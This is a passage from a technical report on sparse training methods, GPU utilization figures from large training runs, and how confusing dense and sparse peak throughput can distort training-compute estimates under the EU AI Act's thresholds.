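- Some features are nonzero for most tokens. The program sets aside the 5% of features with the fewest zeros and multiplies them densely.
- Neighboring tokens tend to activate the same features, which puts many nonzero values in one group. The program shuffles the tokens before the MLP block and restores their order afterwards.

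The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 63 billion tokens, using H100s but only emulating the sparsity. The final loss was 2.654 with SwiGLU, the usual activation function in current language models, 2.651 with dense squared ReLU, and 2.652 with the sparse method. The paper calls these figures perplexity, but they are typical of the loss. Without shuffling, the loss stalled at 2.919. When the backward pass could use activations that the forward pass had dropped, training broke down at about 42,000 steps.

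The sparse method thus lost almost nothing, on a model about as large as the biggest GPT-2 that Hu and colleagues trained. The speed-up is less certain, because Haziza and colleagues were still developing some of the software and did not time a training step of the whole model. Their new kernels made the forward pass of an MLP block up to 1.3 times as fast, close to the limit of 1.33 when one of the block's two matrix products is sparse. A kernel for the backward pass was also faster than a dense one.

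To use squared ReLU, a developer also has to decide against SwiGLU before training starts. This may not matter much, since the two had nearly equal losses and NVIDIA had already used squared ReLU in Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model.

### Meta's sparse and dense steps

*To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026), from a larger Meta project that included two of the same researchers, makes all six matrix products in the MLP block sparse. Activations could not make two of these products sparse, so those two use 2:4 weights, pruned with S-STE's shrinking function. The first weight matrix is sparse only in the forward pass and the second only in the backward pass, so no mask has to work in both directions.

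The other four matrix products use the V:N:M format instead of 2:4 activations. This format removes whole columns before the 2:4 step and can skip 87.5% or more of the multiplications. Natural zeros are too scattered for it, so the program groups similar columns of the first weight matrix into clusters and assigns each token to a few of them, much as a mixture-of-experts model assigns tokens to experts. It then reorders the tokens so that those with the same clusters are adjacent. This process begins after 1,000 ordinary training steps, once the activations have become sparse.

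Training with sparse steps alone reduced quality. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the average score on six benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 50.8%. (The paper prints 46.7%, but the six scores that it lists average 50.8%.) Madhyastha and colleagues therefore switch to dense steps for the last part of the run, as earlier methods did, and this recovered the loss:

| Llama model, trained on H200s | Sparse steps, then dense steps | Loss, dense training | Loss, sparse then dense | Benchmark average, dense training | Benchmark average, sparse then dense |
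|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 30,000 + 30,000 | 2.758 | 2.755 | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 10,000 + 38,000 | 1.863 | 1.866 | 65.1% | 65.2% |

Madhyastha and colleagues write in their paper's summary that this can speed up training "end-to-end by 1.4 to 1.7×", but they did not time a complete run. They timed individual matrix products, which ran about 1.5 times as fast with 2:4 weights and about 6 times as fast with V:N:M activations, and calculated from these that a sparse step is 2.2 times as fast as a dense one. If half the steps are sparse, the whole run is about 1.37 times as fast. Their results table lists speedups of 1.35× for the smaller model and 1.39× for the larger, both below the range in the summary.

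The figure for the larger model cannot be right if the dense run also had 48,000 steps. Even if the 10,000 sparse steps took no time, the other 38,000 would limit the speed-up to 48/38, or 1.26. If each sparse step ran 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, the overall speed-up would be 1.13.

The estimate of 2.2 is optimistic because it requires the MLP blocks to take up about 80% of the training time. The paper's analysis gives 80% as the upper end for large models, but its summary gives the blocks' share of the operations as up to 50%. At 50%, a sparse step would be 1.5 times as fast as a dense one, and the 1-billion-parameter run would be 1.2 times as fast. That is no better than the speed-ups measured in 2024, although the loss is much closer to that of dense training.

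The calculation also assumes that communication between chips overlaps entirely with arithmetic. Faster arithmetic leaves less time for that overlap, so chips in a large cluster might spend more of each step waiting.

### Low-rank weights with sparse activations

In *ELAS*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) combine squared ReLU and 2:4 sparse activations with low-rank weights. Each weight matrix is the product of two thinner ones throughout training, which reduces their largest model from 1.34 billion parameters to 609 million. They trained models of four sizes on RTX 3090s and A100s and compared the results with those of ordinary training and of LORO, the low-rank method that ELAS builds on.

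| Nominal size | Tokens | Perplexity, full weights | Perplexity, LORO | Perplexity, ELAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.1 billion | 34.06 | 33.87 | 34.12 |
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 24.36 | 24.78 | 24.80 |
| 350 million | 6.4 billion | 18.80 | 19.66 | 19.94 |
| 1 billion | 13.1 billion | 15.56 | 15.53 | 15.69 |

Adding sparsity to LORO raised perplexity by between 0.02 and 0.28. It also cut the memory for MLP activations by 44%, the saving expected from compressing 16-bit values into the 2:4 format.

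ELAS has no measured training speed-up. Li and colleagues report that its MLP blocks run 1.5 to 2.75 times as fast as full-size ones in most tests, but those tests measured inference, and they don't separate the effect of sparsity from that of much smaller weight matrices. For short texts, the smallest model ran at half the speed of the ordinary version.

Their experiments confirm that training with sparse activations needs to start with dense steps. Without them, the smallest model failed to train and the next smallest reached a perplexity of 29.7 instead of 24.8. A thousand dense steps were enough. Applying S-STE's shrinking function to activations made the 1-billion-parameter model fail, and keeping the two largest values worked better.

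### How far this is from frontier scale

The table lists the largest model each group trained to test quality and the speed-up the group reported. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Work | Largest model trained | Tokens | Difference from dense training | Training speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1.56 billion | – | Loss 0.090 higher | 1.2, measured |
| PyTorch | 0.3 billion (images) | – | Accuracy 0.1 points lower | 1.06, measured over a full run |
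| S-STE | 0.77 billion | – | Loss 0.054 higher | 1.18, measured |
| SLoPe | 0.77 billion | – | Higher perplexity | Up to 1.25, measured on other models |
| Haziza and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 63 billion | Loss 0.002 lower | 1.3, measured for parts of the MLP block |
| Madhyastha and colleagues | 7 billion | – | Loss 0.003 higher | 1.35 to 1.39, projected |
| ELAS | 1 billion | 13.1 billion | Perplexity 0.13 higher | – |

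Madhyastha and colleagues put the training compute of the largest models at more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the six-FLOP rule, Haziza and colleagues' run of 1.5 billion parameters and 63 billion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth of that. Madhyastha and colleagues give the number of steps for their 7-billion-parameter model but not the number of tokens. Haziza and colleagues list settings for a model of that size with about 2 million tokens per step. If Madhyastha and colleagues used the same amount, their run processed about 100 billion tokens and took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 2,400 times less than the largest models. Meta trained the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B on 150 times as many tokens.

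At the scales tested, the 2026 work largely solves the accuracy problem that limited earlier methods. It also makes every matrix product in the MLP block sparse without transposable masks. It does not include a measured speed-up for a complete training run.

The dense steps may limit the speed-up more as models grow. In Meta's experiments, they made up half of the run for the 1-billion-parameter model and 79% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if larger ones need an even greater share of dense steps, sparsity will save little time. If 90% of the steps were dense, the speed-up could not exceed 1.11 times, however fast the sparse steps were.

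Most methods also leave the attention layers dense. SLoPe prunes the weights in these layers too, with some loss of accuracy. Hu, Zhu and Chen list the attention layers as a problem for future work.

Sparsity also competes with lower precision in training, as it does in inference. On a Blackwell chip, Qin found that sparse 4-bit layers run nearly five times as fast as dense 16-bit ones when they process many tokens at once. Sparsity contributes a factor of 1.4 and lower precision a factor of 3.5. A developer who can train at 4 bits would therefore gain more from that change than from any sparse method tested so far. Developers could in principle combine the two, but none of these experiments trained with 4-bit numbers. The pruning functions described here also choose values one at a time, while Blackwell's fast 4-bit mode needs them chosen in pairs.

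## What large training runs report using and achieving

The most detailed public accounts of large training runs describe dense training, and developers who report efficiency measure it against the dense peak. Their 16-bit runs reach about 40% of that peak.

### Model FLOP utilization

The formula for model FLOP utilization (MFU) is

MFU = (model FLOP per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

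For the first term, the Kempner Institute's *MFU*, a page on the training software of a Harvard research center, extends the six-FLOP rule to include attention:

model FLOP per token = 6 × active parameters + 12 × layers × width × text length

"Width" is the number of activations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so at a text length of 8,192 tokens the second term adds about 8%. Some engineers halve that term because a language model compares each token only with earlier ones. Two MFU figures for the same run can therefore differ by a few percent even if both use the same peak.

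Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips execute, including those repeated to save memory, which MFU excludes. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a tool for predicting the speed of AI systems, cites both figures for the training of the language model PaLM on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. HFU was 57.8% and MFU was 46.2%, so the chips executed about 25% more operations than the model needed. Repeating the entire forward pass would have added 33%, since that pass takes 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter. Extra recomputation can raise HFU without making training faster, so MFU is the better basis for comparing runs.

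### Which peak is in the denominator

Meta's figures show which peak its engineers used. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they report 430 TFLOP/s per H100 as an MFU of 43%, and 380 TFLOP/s as 38%. Both pairs imply a peak of about 1,000 TFLOP/s, which matches the H100's dense 16-bit peak of 989. A typical rate of 400 TFLOP/s gives

400 / 989 ≈ 40% of the dense peak

400 / 1,979 ≈ 20% of the sparse peak

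The Allen Institute for AI also used the dense peak as the denominator for its open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version trained at 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, with an MFU of about 41%. By the six-FLOP rule, that speed corresponds to 376 TFLOP/s, which is 38% of an H100's dense peak and 19% of its sparse peak. The difference between 38% and 41% comes from attention, which the rule leaves out.

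The Kempner Institute's software has the dense peaks of the H100 and A100 built in. Its documentation says that large models on H100s typically reach 25–40% of peak, that 40–55% is well tuned, and that anything below 25% suggests a problem. Dividing by the sparse peak instead would halve these percentages, so many well-tuned runs would fall below 25% and look faulty.

Precision can cause the same confusion. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its DeepSeek-V3 model mostly with 8-bit numbers on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, that comes to

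(6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion) / (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 TFLOP/s per GPU

This throughput is 35% of the dense 16-bit peak but 17% of the dense 8-bit peak, which is the correct comparison for most of the run's arithmetic. The sparse 16-bit peak equals the dense 8-bit peak, so the 17% alone doesn't show which of the two it was calculated from.

The Kempner Institute's software uses the 16-bit peak by default, which makes MFU wrong by a factor of about two for 8-bit training, according to its documentation. Dividing by the smaller 16-bit peak makes MFU too high, although the documentation describes it as too low.

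### What the training reports describe

The table covers five open models from 2024 to 2026. A dash means that the developer gives no figure.

| Model | Chip | Main precision | Throughput per chip | MFU | Evidence on 2:4 sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 16-bit | 380–430 TFLOP/s | 38–43% | MFU uses the dense peak |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 8-bit | 343 TFLOP/s (calculated) | 17% (calculated) | Detailed account of kernels, no mention |
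| Olmo 3 32B | H100 | 16-bit | 1,960 tokens/s | 41% | MFU uses the dense peak |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | GB200 (final phase) | 4-bit | – | – | Names dense kernels |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 8-bit, some 4-bit | – | – | Detailed account of kernels, no mention |

NVIDIA's largest Nemotron model is the clearest case of a large model trained without 2:4 sparsity. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. All three matrix products in training used 4-bit kernels from cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for dense products. The company's 2:4 kernels are in a separate library, cuSPARSELt.

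DeepSeek's engineers also explain their kernels in detail. For DeepSeek-V3, they ran all three matrix products with 8-bit numbers, gave each small block of values its own scale factor, and added up the results at higher precision. They write that this "theoretically doubles the computational speed" compared with 16-bit training. The doubling comes from precision alone, and they claim no further gain from sparsity. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that they replaced cuBLAS entirely with their own library, DeepGEMM. The report's frequent uses of the word "sparse" refer to sparse attention.

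These developers report so much else about their training that their silence on sparsity is evidence that they did not use it. Experimental sparse training shows that a developer using 2:4 sparsity would have to choose a mask, update it, and probably finish with dense steps. These choices can all affect the model's quality, so engineers who describe how they round their gradients would be unlikely to leave them out.

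If a report says little about kernels, its failure to mention sparsity is much weaker evidence that training was dense. Reporting MFU against the dense peak, as Meta and the Allen Institute do, suggests dense training but doesn't prove it, because a sparse run could also reach 40% of the dense peak. Only a figure above 100% would show that the chips had skipped operations.

Developers of closed models publish too little to show whether they train with structured sparsity. OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe the kernels used to train their leading models or how much of the peak their training reaches. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, for which it advertises no sparse peak, so it probably has nothing to gain from the 2:4 pattern. The evidence for dense training is strong for DeepSeek and NVIDIA, moderate for Meta and the Allen Institute, and mostly indirect for the companies with the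 most capable models.

### The best recent throughput

NVIDIA regularly publishes training speeds for well-known models. The table's figures come from *Performance*, an NVIDIA page about its training software (updated in 2026), except those for DeepSeek-V3 on the H100, which come from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

NVIDIA doesn't give MFU, so the last column shows each speed divided by the chip's dense peak at the stated precision. The GB200 and GB300 are versions of the B200 and B300 for racks of 72 chips, and their peaks are about 11% higher than those of the versions in eight-chip servers. Both have a peak of 5 PFLOP/s at 8 bits, and the GB300 has a peak of 15 PFLOP/s at 4 bits.

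| Model | Chip | Precision | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of dense peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 8-bit | 822 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB200 | 8-bit | 2,129 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB300 | 8-bit | 2,646 | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB300 | 4-bit | 3,575 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | 8-bit | 1,292 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | 8-bit | 1,648 | 33% |
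| Qwen3-235B | GB300 | 8-bit | 1,335 | 27% |
| Kimi K2 | GB300 | 8-bit | 1,099 | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | GB300 | 8-bit | 1,081 | 22% |

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model and the other four are mixtures of experts, which reach a much smaller share of the peak. The 4-bit run is also far from its peak. Going from 8 to 4 bits triples the GB300's dense peak but makes training only 1.35 times as fast. Part of the reason may be that 4-bit training keeps some of the model at higher precision, as NVIDIA did with the last 16 layers and all the attention projections in Nemotron 3 Ultra.

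These are short benchmark runs with NVIDIA's own settings, so they aren't evidence of how Alibaba, Moonshot AI and OpenAI trained Qwen3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss. The mixture-of-experts results in the Megatron Core report are also for the case where every expert receives the same number of tokens, which real training only approximates. Even so, a real run can be faster than a benchmark. DeepSeek's GPU-hours work out to about 1,540 tokens per second per H800 in 2024, while NVIDIA's 2026 benchmark of the same model reached 1,412 per H100.

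MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* summarizes the June 2026 results. The cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s, and Microsoft trained Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200s. MFU can't be calculated from these times without the number of tokens each run processed. The nearest substitute is the 1,648 TFLOP/s in the table, which NVIDIA measured separately for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s.

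NVIDIA lists six optimizations behind its MLPerf results, and 2:4 sparsity is not among them. This is only weak evidence about whether large training runs use sparsity, because the benchmark's main division requires everyone to train the same model, which leaves little room for pruning.

Much of the recent progress came from software. On the same GB300 chips, NVIDIA's training speed for DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s in three months, or from 26% to 33% of the dense peak. With JAX, Google's machine-learning library, NVIDIA reports a nearly tenfold gain in six months, to 1,025 TFLOP/s, which implies a starting point of about 2% of the peak.

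### Time outside matrix products

Tensor Cores are idle whenever the chip does something other than multiply matrices. In measurements by NVIDIA's engineers, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3.1 405B but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. *How To Scale Your Model* gives about 80% of the dense peak as achievable on an H100. If the matrix multiplications ran at that rate, MFU could not exceed about 56% for the Llama model and 40% for DeepSeek-V3.

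The same figures imply a limit on how much 2:4 sparsity could speed up training. If matrix products take half the training time, doubling the speed of all of them would make training 1.33 times as fast. A more realistic speed-up of 1.5 times for two of the three products would make it about 1.13 times as fast.

Some of the remaining time goes to memory-bound steps such as normalization. Mixture-of-experts models add more of this work because they have to sort tokens by expert and then put them back in order, which takes about 9% of a layer's time even after optimization. They also multiply smaller matrices, which is less efficient.

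The GPU can also sit idle while it waits for instructions from the CPU. As the arithmetic gets faster, this delay takes a larger share of the time, and on the GB200 it became the main bottleneck for 8-bit training of DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA recorded a whole training step in advance so that the GPU could run it without further instructions. This and merging small operations sped up training by more than 8% for DeepSeek-V3 and by 93% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

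### Communication

The experts of a large model are spread over many chips, so every layer has to send each token to its experts and collect the results. Without optimization, this exchange can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. DeepSeek's engineers found that communication would take about as long as computation, so they arranged for the two to run at the same time.

Overlapping computation with communication leaves less of the H800 available for computation, because some of its multiprocessors have to manage the traffic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the chip's 132 multiprocessors for this. The Tensor Cores are inside the multiprocessors, so up to about 15% of them were unavailable for matrix products.

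*DeepSeek-V4* gives a formula for the bandwidth needed to hide this traffic behind computation. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the traffic stays hidden if the chip performs no more than 6,144 FLOP in the time it takes to send one byte. A chip computing at 5 PFLOP/s would need to exchange about 0.8 trillion bytes per second. Links within an NVL72 rack carry up to 1.8 trillion bytes per second per chip, but the network between racks carries only about 0.1 trillion. Faster arithmetic, from sparsity or otherwise, would raise the required bandwidth in proportion.

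NVIDIA's benchmarks show how much the links between chips matter. A B300 server connects eight chips directly, while a GB300 rack connects 72. On eight chips, the GB300 trains the small model Qwen3-30B 11% faster, which is exactly the difference between the two peaks. On 256 chips, it trains DeepSeek-V3 79% faster. For DeepSeek-V3 on the B300 servers, the engineers kept each layer's experts within eight chips, instead of spreading them over 32 as on the GB300, and had to split the layers into eight successive stages instead of two.

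### Idle pipeline stages

Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into stages. Each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. The later stages are idle at the start of a training step and the earlier ones at the end, and this idle time is called a bubble.

DeepSeek used 16 pipeline stages. Suppose each stage takes one unit of time for the forward pass of a small batch and two for the backward pass, with half of the backward time spent on the weight gradient. By the formulas in DeepSeek's report, the standard schedule leaves each stage idle for 45 units per training step. DeepSeek's schedule, which feeds batches in from both ends of the pipeline, reduces this to at most 14.

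Stages also wait for each other if some have more work. For MLPerf, NVIDIA's engineers redistributed DeepSeek-V3's layers until the imbalance was below 1%, which saved 4% of the training time.

### Failures and power

MFU usually describes a run while it is working. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) accounts for interruptions with a separate factor, goodput, the share of the time that goes to useful training:

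hardware compute = model compute / (MFU × goodput)

Hardware compute here means the operations the chips could have performed at peak while the run occupied them. Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions, most due to hardware, in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, but kept goodput above 90%. A run with an MFU of 40% and a goodput of 90% achieves 36% of the dense peak over its full duration.

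Training can also go wrong without any hardware fault. Nemotron 3 Ultra's error began to rise at about 8 trillion tokens, after NVIDIA's engineers had reduced the precision of some gradient sums to save network traffic. They returned to an earlier checkpoint and restored the higher precision. The error rose again at about 16 trillion tokens, for reasons they could not determine, and they restarted from about 15 trillion. This restart alone discarded roughly a trillion tokens of training, or 5% of the final total.

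Power also limits throughput, because a chip slows down when it reaches its maximum power. DeepSeek's engineers found that the better they overlapped arithmetic, memory access and communication, the more often this happened, because all three draw power at once. They ask chip makers to leave more power headroom for such workloads. NVIDIA cites the GB300's higher power limit as one reason it trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 in MLPerf, although both have the same dense 8-bit peak.

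## How the wrong peak distorts an estimate of training compute

Multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the peak throughput per chip and the utilization gives an estimate of a model's training compute. The utilization must be measured against the same peak. Developers normally measure it against the dense peak, so using a sparse peak from a data sheet doubles the estimate.

### The hardware method in the EU guidelines

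The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which rules apply to a model. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

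An annex to the guidelines describes two ways to estimate training compute. One is to count the operations from the model's design, usually with the six-FLOP rule. The other is the hardware method:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the "peak theoretical performance" of each chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average utilization. For a mixture of chips, H is an average weighted by the number of each type.

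The annex does not mention sparsity, so H could be either the dense or the sparse peak. The Commission's worked examples use 300 TFLOP/s for the A100 and 989 for the H100, which are dense figures. But a developer who takes the H100's peak from NVIDIA's data sheet could easily use the sparse figure, 1,979 TFLOP/s.

The annex doesn't define U precisely either. Developers may leave out operations that the chips repeat to save memory, so U should be MFU, not hardware FLOP utilization.

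Developers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions. An estimate that is twice the true value is off by 50% of the reported figure, and one that is half the true value is off by 100%, so both fall outside the margin. For the 4-bit peaks of NVIDIA's newest chips, mistaking the sparse peak for the dense one would cause a smaller error, 25% of the reported figure on the B300 and 30% on Rubin, which could stay within the margin if the rest of the estimate were exact.

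The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its powers over AI models took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can now fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's download page still listed the July 2025 version of the guidelines in late August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update for clients, dates them to 2026 but describes the same 10²³ threshold, so the date is probably a mistake. The 10²⁵ threshold may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

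### Four ways to combine peak and utilization

Multiplying utilization by the peak it was measured against gives the achieved throughput, whether that peak is dense or sparse. The error comes from measuring utilization against one peak and multiplying it by the other.

Llama 3.1 405B shows the size of the effect. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a copy of Meta's model card, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* lists 400 TFLOP/s per chip for the main configuration of 16,384 chips, about 40% of the dense peak and 20% of the sparse peak.

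| Peak used | Utilization relative to | Throughput per chip | Training compute | Ratio to Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense peak | 989 × 40% ≈ 396 TFLOP/s | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |
| Sparse | Sparse peak | 1,979 × 20% ≈ 396 TFLOP/s | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |
| Sparse | Dense peak | 1,979 × 40% ≈ 792 TFLOP/s | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 |
| Dense | Sparse peak | 989 × 20% ≈ 198 TFLOP/s | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 |

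Meta's figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the six-FLOP rule:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The correct hardware estimate is 16% higher, partly because the rule leaves out attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ for a count that includes attention and the stage of training on very long texts. The GPU-hours may also include interruptions and the fine-tuning that followed the main run.

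All four results for this model are above 10²⁵ FLOP, so using the wrong peak would not change how the AI Act treats it. The wrong peak could matter for the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, whose model card gives 7.0 million H100-hours. If its utilization was also 40% of the dense peak, the hardware estimate is just under 10²⁵ FLOP, and using the sparse peak would raise it to 2.0 × 10²⁵. The six-FLOP rule, with about 15 trillion tokens, gives only 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

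### A model just above the lower threshold

The European Commission does not name the models in its examples. "Model B" generates images and has 1 billion parameters, and its developer used 200,000 A100-hours. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 TFLOP/s and a utilization of 50%:

200,000 × 3,600 × 300 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

The guidelines round this to 10²³. With the sparse peak and the same utilization, the result would be about 2.2 × 10²³.

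Doubling the estimate would not change Model B's classification, since 1.08 × 10²³ is already 8% above the threshold, but halving it would. If the developer measured 25% utilization against the sparse peak and then multiplied it by the dense peak, the estimate would be 5.4 × 10²², well below the threshold.

The 50% utilization is an assumption, and any utilization below about 46% would also put the model under 10²³. The six-FLOP rule may not be enough to show whether the model is under that figure. Erben and colleagues point out that convolutional image models reuse the same parameters across an image, so their compute depends on image size as well as the number of parameters.

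### The Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI

Some guidance omits utilization. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, accepts an approximation that multiplies total chip-days by the chip's peak throughput. It calls counting operations more precise and often preferable, but suggests that companies could use the hardware approach for a first assessment.

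An estimate without a utilization factor gives the most computation the chips could have done, which is usually much more than they actually did. For Llama 3.1 405B, such an estimate is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the dense peak, nearly three times Meta's figure, and 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the sparse peak, nearly six times Meta's figure.

The approximation can still rule models out, because a run whose maximum compute is below a threshold cannot have exceeded it. At the dense 16-bit peak, H100s need at least 2.8 million chip-hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the sparse peak would lower this minimum to 1.4 million, so a company would examine some runs that could not have reached the threshold. The brief doesn't specify which peak to use.

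Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because it often has to guess the utilization. Otherwise, it multiplies chip-time by the peak for the number format and the utilization, which it puts at 30–50% for large training runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020:

2,500 V100-days × 86,400 seconds × 125 TFLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The V100 predates 2:4 sparsity, so it has only one peak for 16-bit matrix products. Someone applying the method to a newer chip has to choose between a dense and a sparse peak, and Epoch AI's instructions for estimating training compute don't mention sparse figures. But Meta's figures show that the typical utilization of 30–50% fits only the dense peak.

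### Why the error is easy to miss

The error from using a doubled peak is hard to spot in the result, because estimates of training compute range over many powers of ten and a factor of two is small compared with their usual uncertainty. Epoch AI labels its most reliable estimates "Confident", which means a 90% probability that the error is within a factor of three in either direction, so an estimate could be twice the true value and still fit the label.

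Readers can't detect the mistake from the utilization figure alone either. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. A utilization of 20% could be a poor result against the dense peak or a normal one against the sparse peak, and 40% looks reasonable against either. The mistake becomes visible only when someone multiplies the utilization by the peak. At 40% of the sparse peak, an H100 would sustain 792 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, almost twice Meta's best result of 430 TFLOP/s. That would also be 80% of the dense peak, about what the chip can reach in matrix products alone.

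An estimate that uses 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100 may still be correct, because that is also the chip's dense peak at 8 bits. The European Commission counts operations the same way at every precision, so an estimate can use 1,979 if the training was in 8-bit numbers. A reader who sees only the final total cannot check whether it was.

Official instructions can also lead to the wrong number. Erben and colleagues tell readers to take the peak for the relevant number format from the chip's data sheet. For the H100, that is the sparse figure, although they put its 16-bit peak at about 1,000 TFLOP/s, the dense figure. They mention elsewhere in their report that a model using 2:4 sparsity needs the corresponding peak, but they leave this out of their measurement instructions.

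The error can be even harder to notice when a cluster has several kinds of chips. Suppose a company uses equal numbers of A100s and H100s and copies the first 16-bit figure on each of NVIDIA's specification sheets. That figure is the dense peak for the A100 (312 TFLOP/s) but the sparse peak for the H100 (1,979 TFLOP/s). The average is then 1,146 TFLOP/s instead of 651, which makes the estimate 1.76 times the correct value. A reviewer might not suspect sparsity because the error isn't a factor of two.

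### Comparing the two methods

Counting operations from parameters and tokens does not require a peak figure, so it provides an independent check on estimates that do. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a spread of ±0.68. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when some of the inputs were guesses.

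Whether the comparison exposes a doubled peak depends on the ratio between the two estimates without the error. If the hardware estimate is 1.4 times the other, doubling it raises the ratio to 2.8, which should prompt someone to look for a mistake. If the hardware estimate is lower than the other by a factor of 1.4, doubling it makes it higher by about the same factor, so the gap looks no more suspicious than before. For Llama 3.1 405B, where good information is available for both estimates, doubling the peak raises the ratio from 1.2 to 2.3.

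A more direct check is to divide the compute from parameters and tokens by the chip-seconds. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives

3.8 × 10²⁵ / (1.11 × 10¹¹) ≈ 340 TFLOP/s per chip

This throughput is 35% of the dense peak and 17% of the sparse peak. An estimate that assumes 792 TFLOP/s is inconsistent with it. Developers can avoid the ambiguity by reporting throughput in TFLOP/s, as Meta did. Readers can then multiply it by the chip-seconds without looking up a peak.

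A ratio near two can also come from assuming too high a utilization, so it does not prove that someone used a sparse peak. For DeepSeek-V3, an analyst who used the correct peak (dense 8-bit) and assumed 40% utilization would get 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from DeepSeek's GPU-hours, compared with 3.3 × 10²⁴ from parameters and tokens. Actual utilization was only about 17%, so the ratio is 2.3, the same as for Llama 3.1 405B with the wrong peak.

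The same check casts doubt on one of the European Commission's examples. "Model H" is a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission uses the dense peak and assumes 50% utilization to estimate 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the six-FLOP rule, this would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. Either the utilization was far below 50% or the chips did work that the rule does not include.

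Erben and colleagues recommend calculating both estimates and reporting their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. This mean is closer to the smaller estimate, so it reduces the effect of a doubled peak, but it can also hide the error. For Llama 3.1 405B, the harmonic mean of 3.8 × 10²⁵ and the doubled estimate of 8.8 × 10²⁵ is 5.3 × 10²⁵. Meta's figure is 28% below that, so the result would satisfy the Commission's 30% margin even though one of the two estimates was badly wrong. Developers should therefore explain any large gap between the estimates before averaging them.

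Outsiders often can't make the comparison, because developers may treat a model's parameter count and the size of its training data as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues favor the hardware method for regulation partly because it reveals less about the model and cloud companies can help verify the chip-hours. But a regulator can't tell from chip-hours alone whether a developer has multiplied them by the wrong peak. The regulator would also need the peak and the utilization, or the throughput per chip.

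## Dense, nonzero or executed: how to count a sparse model's operations

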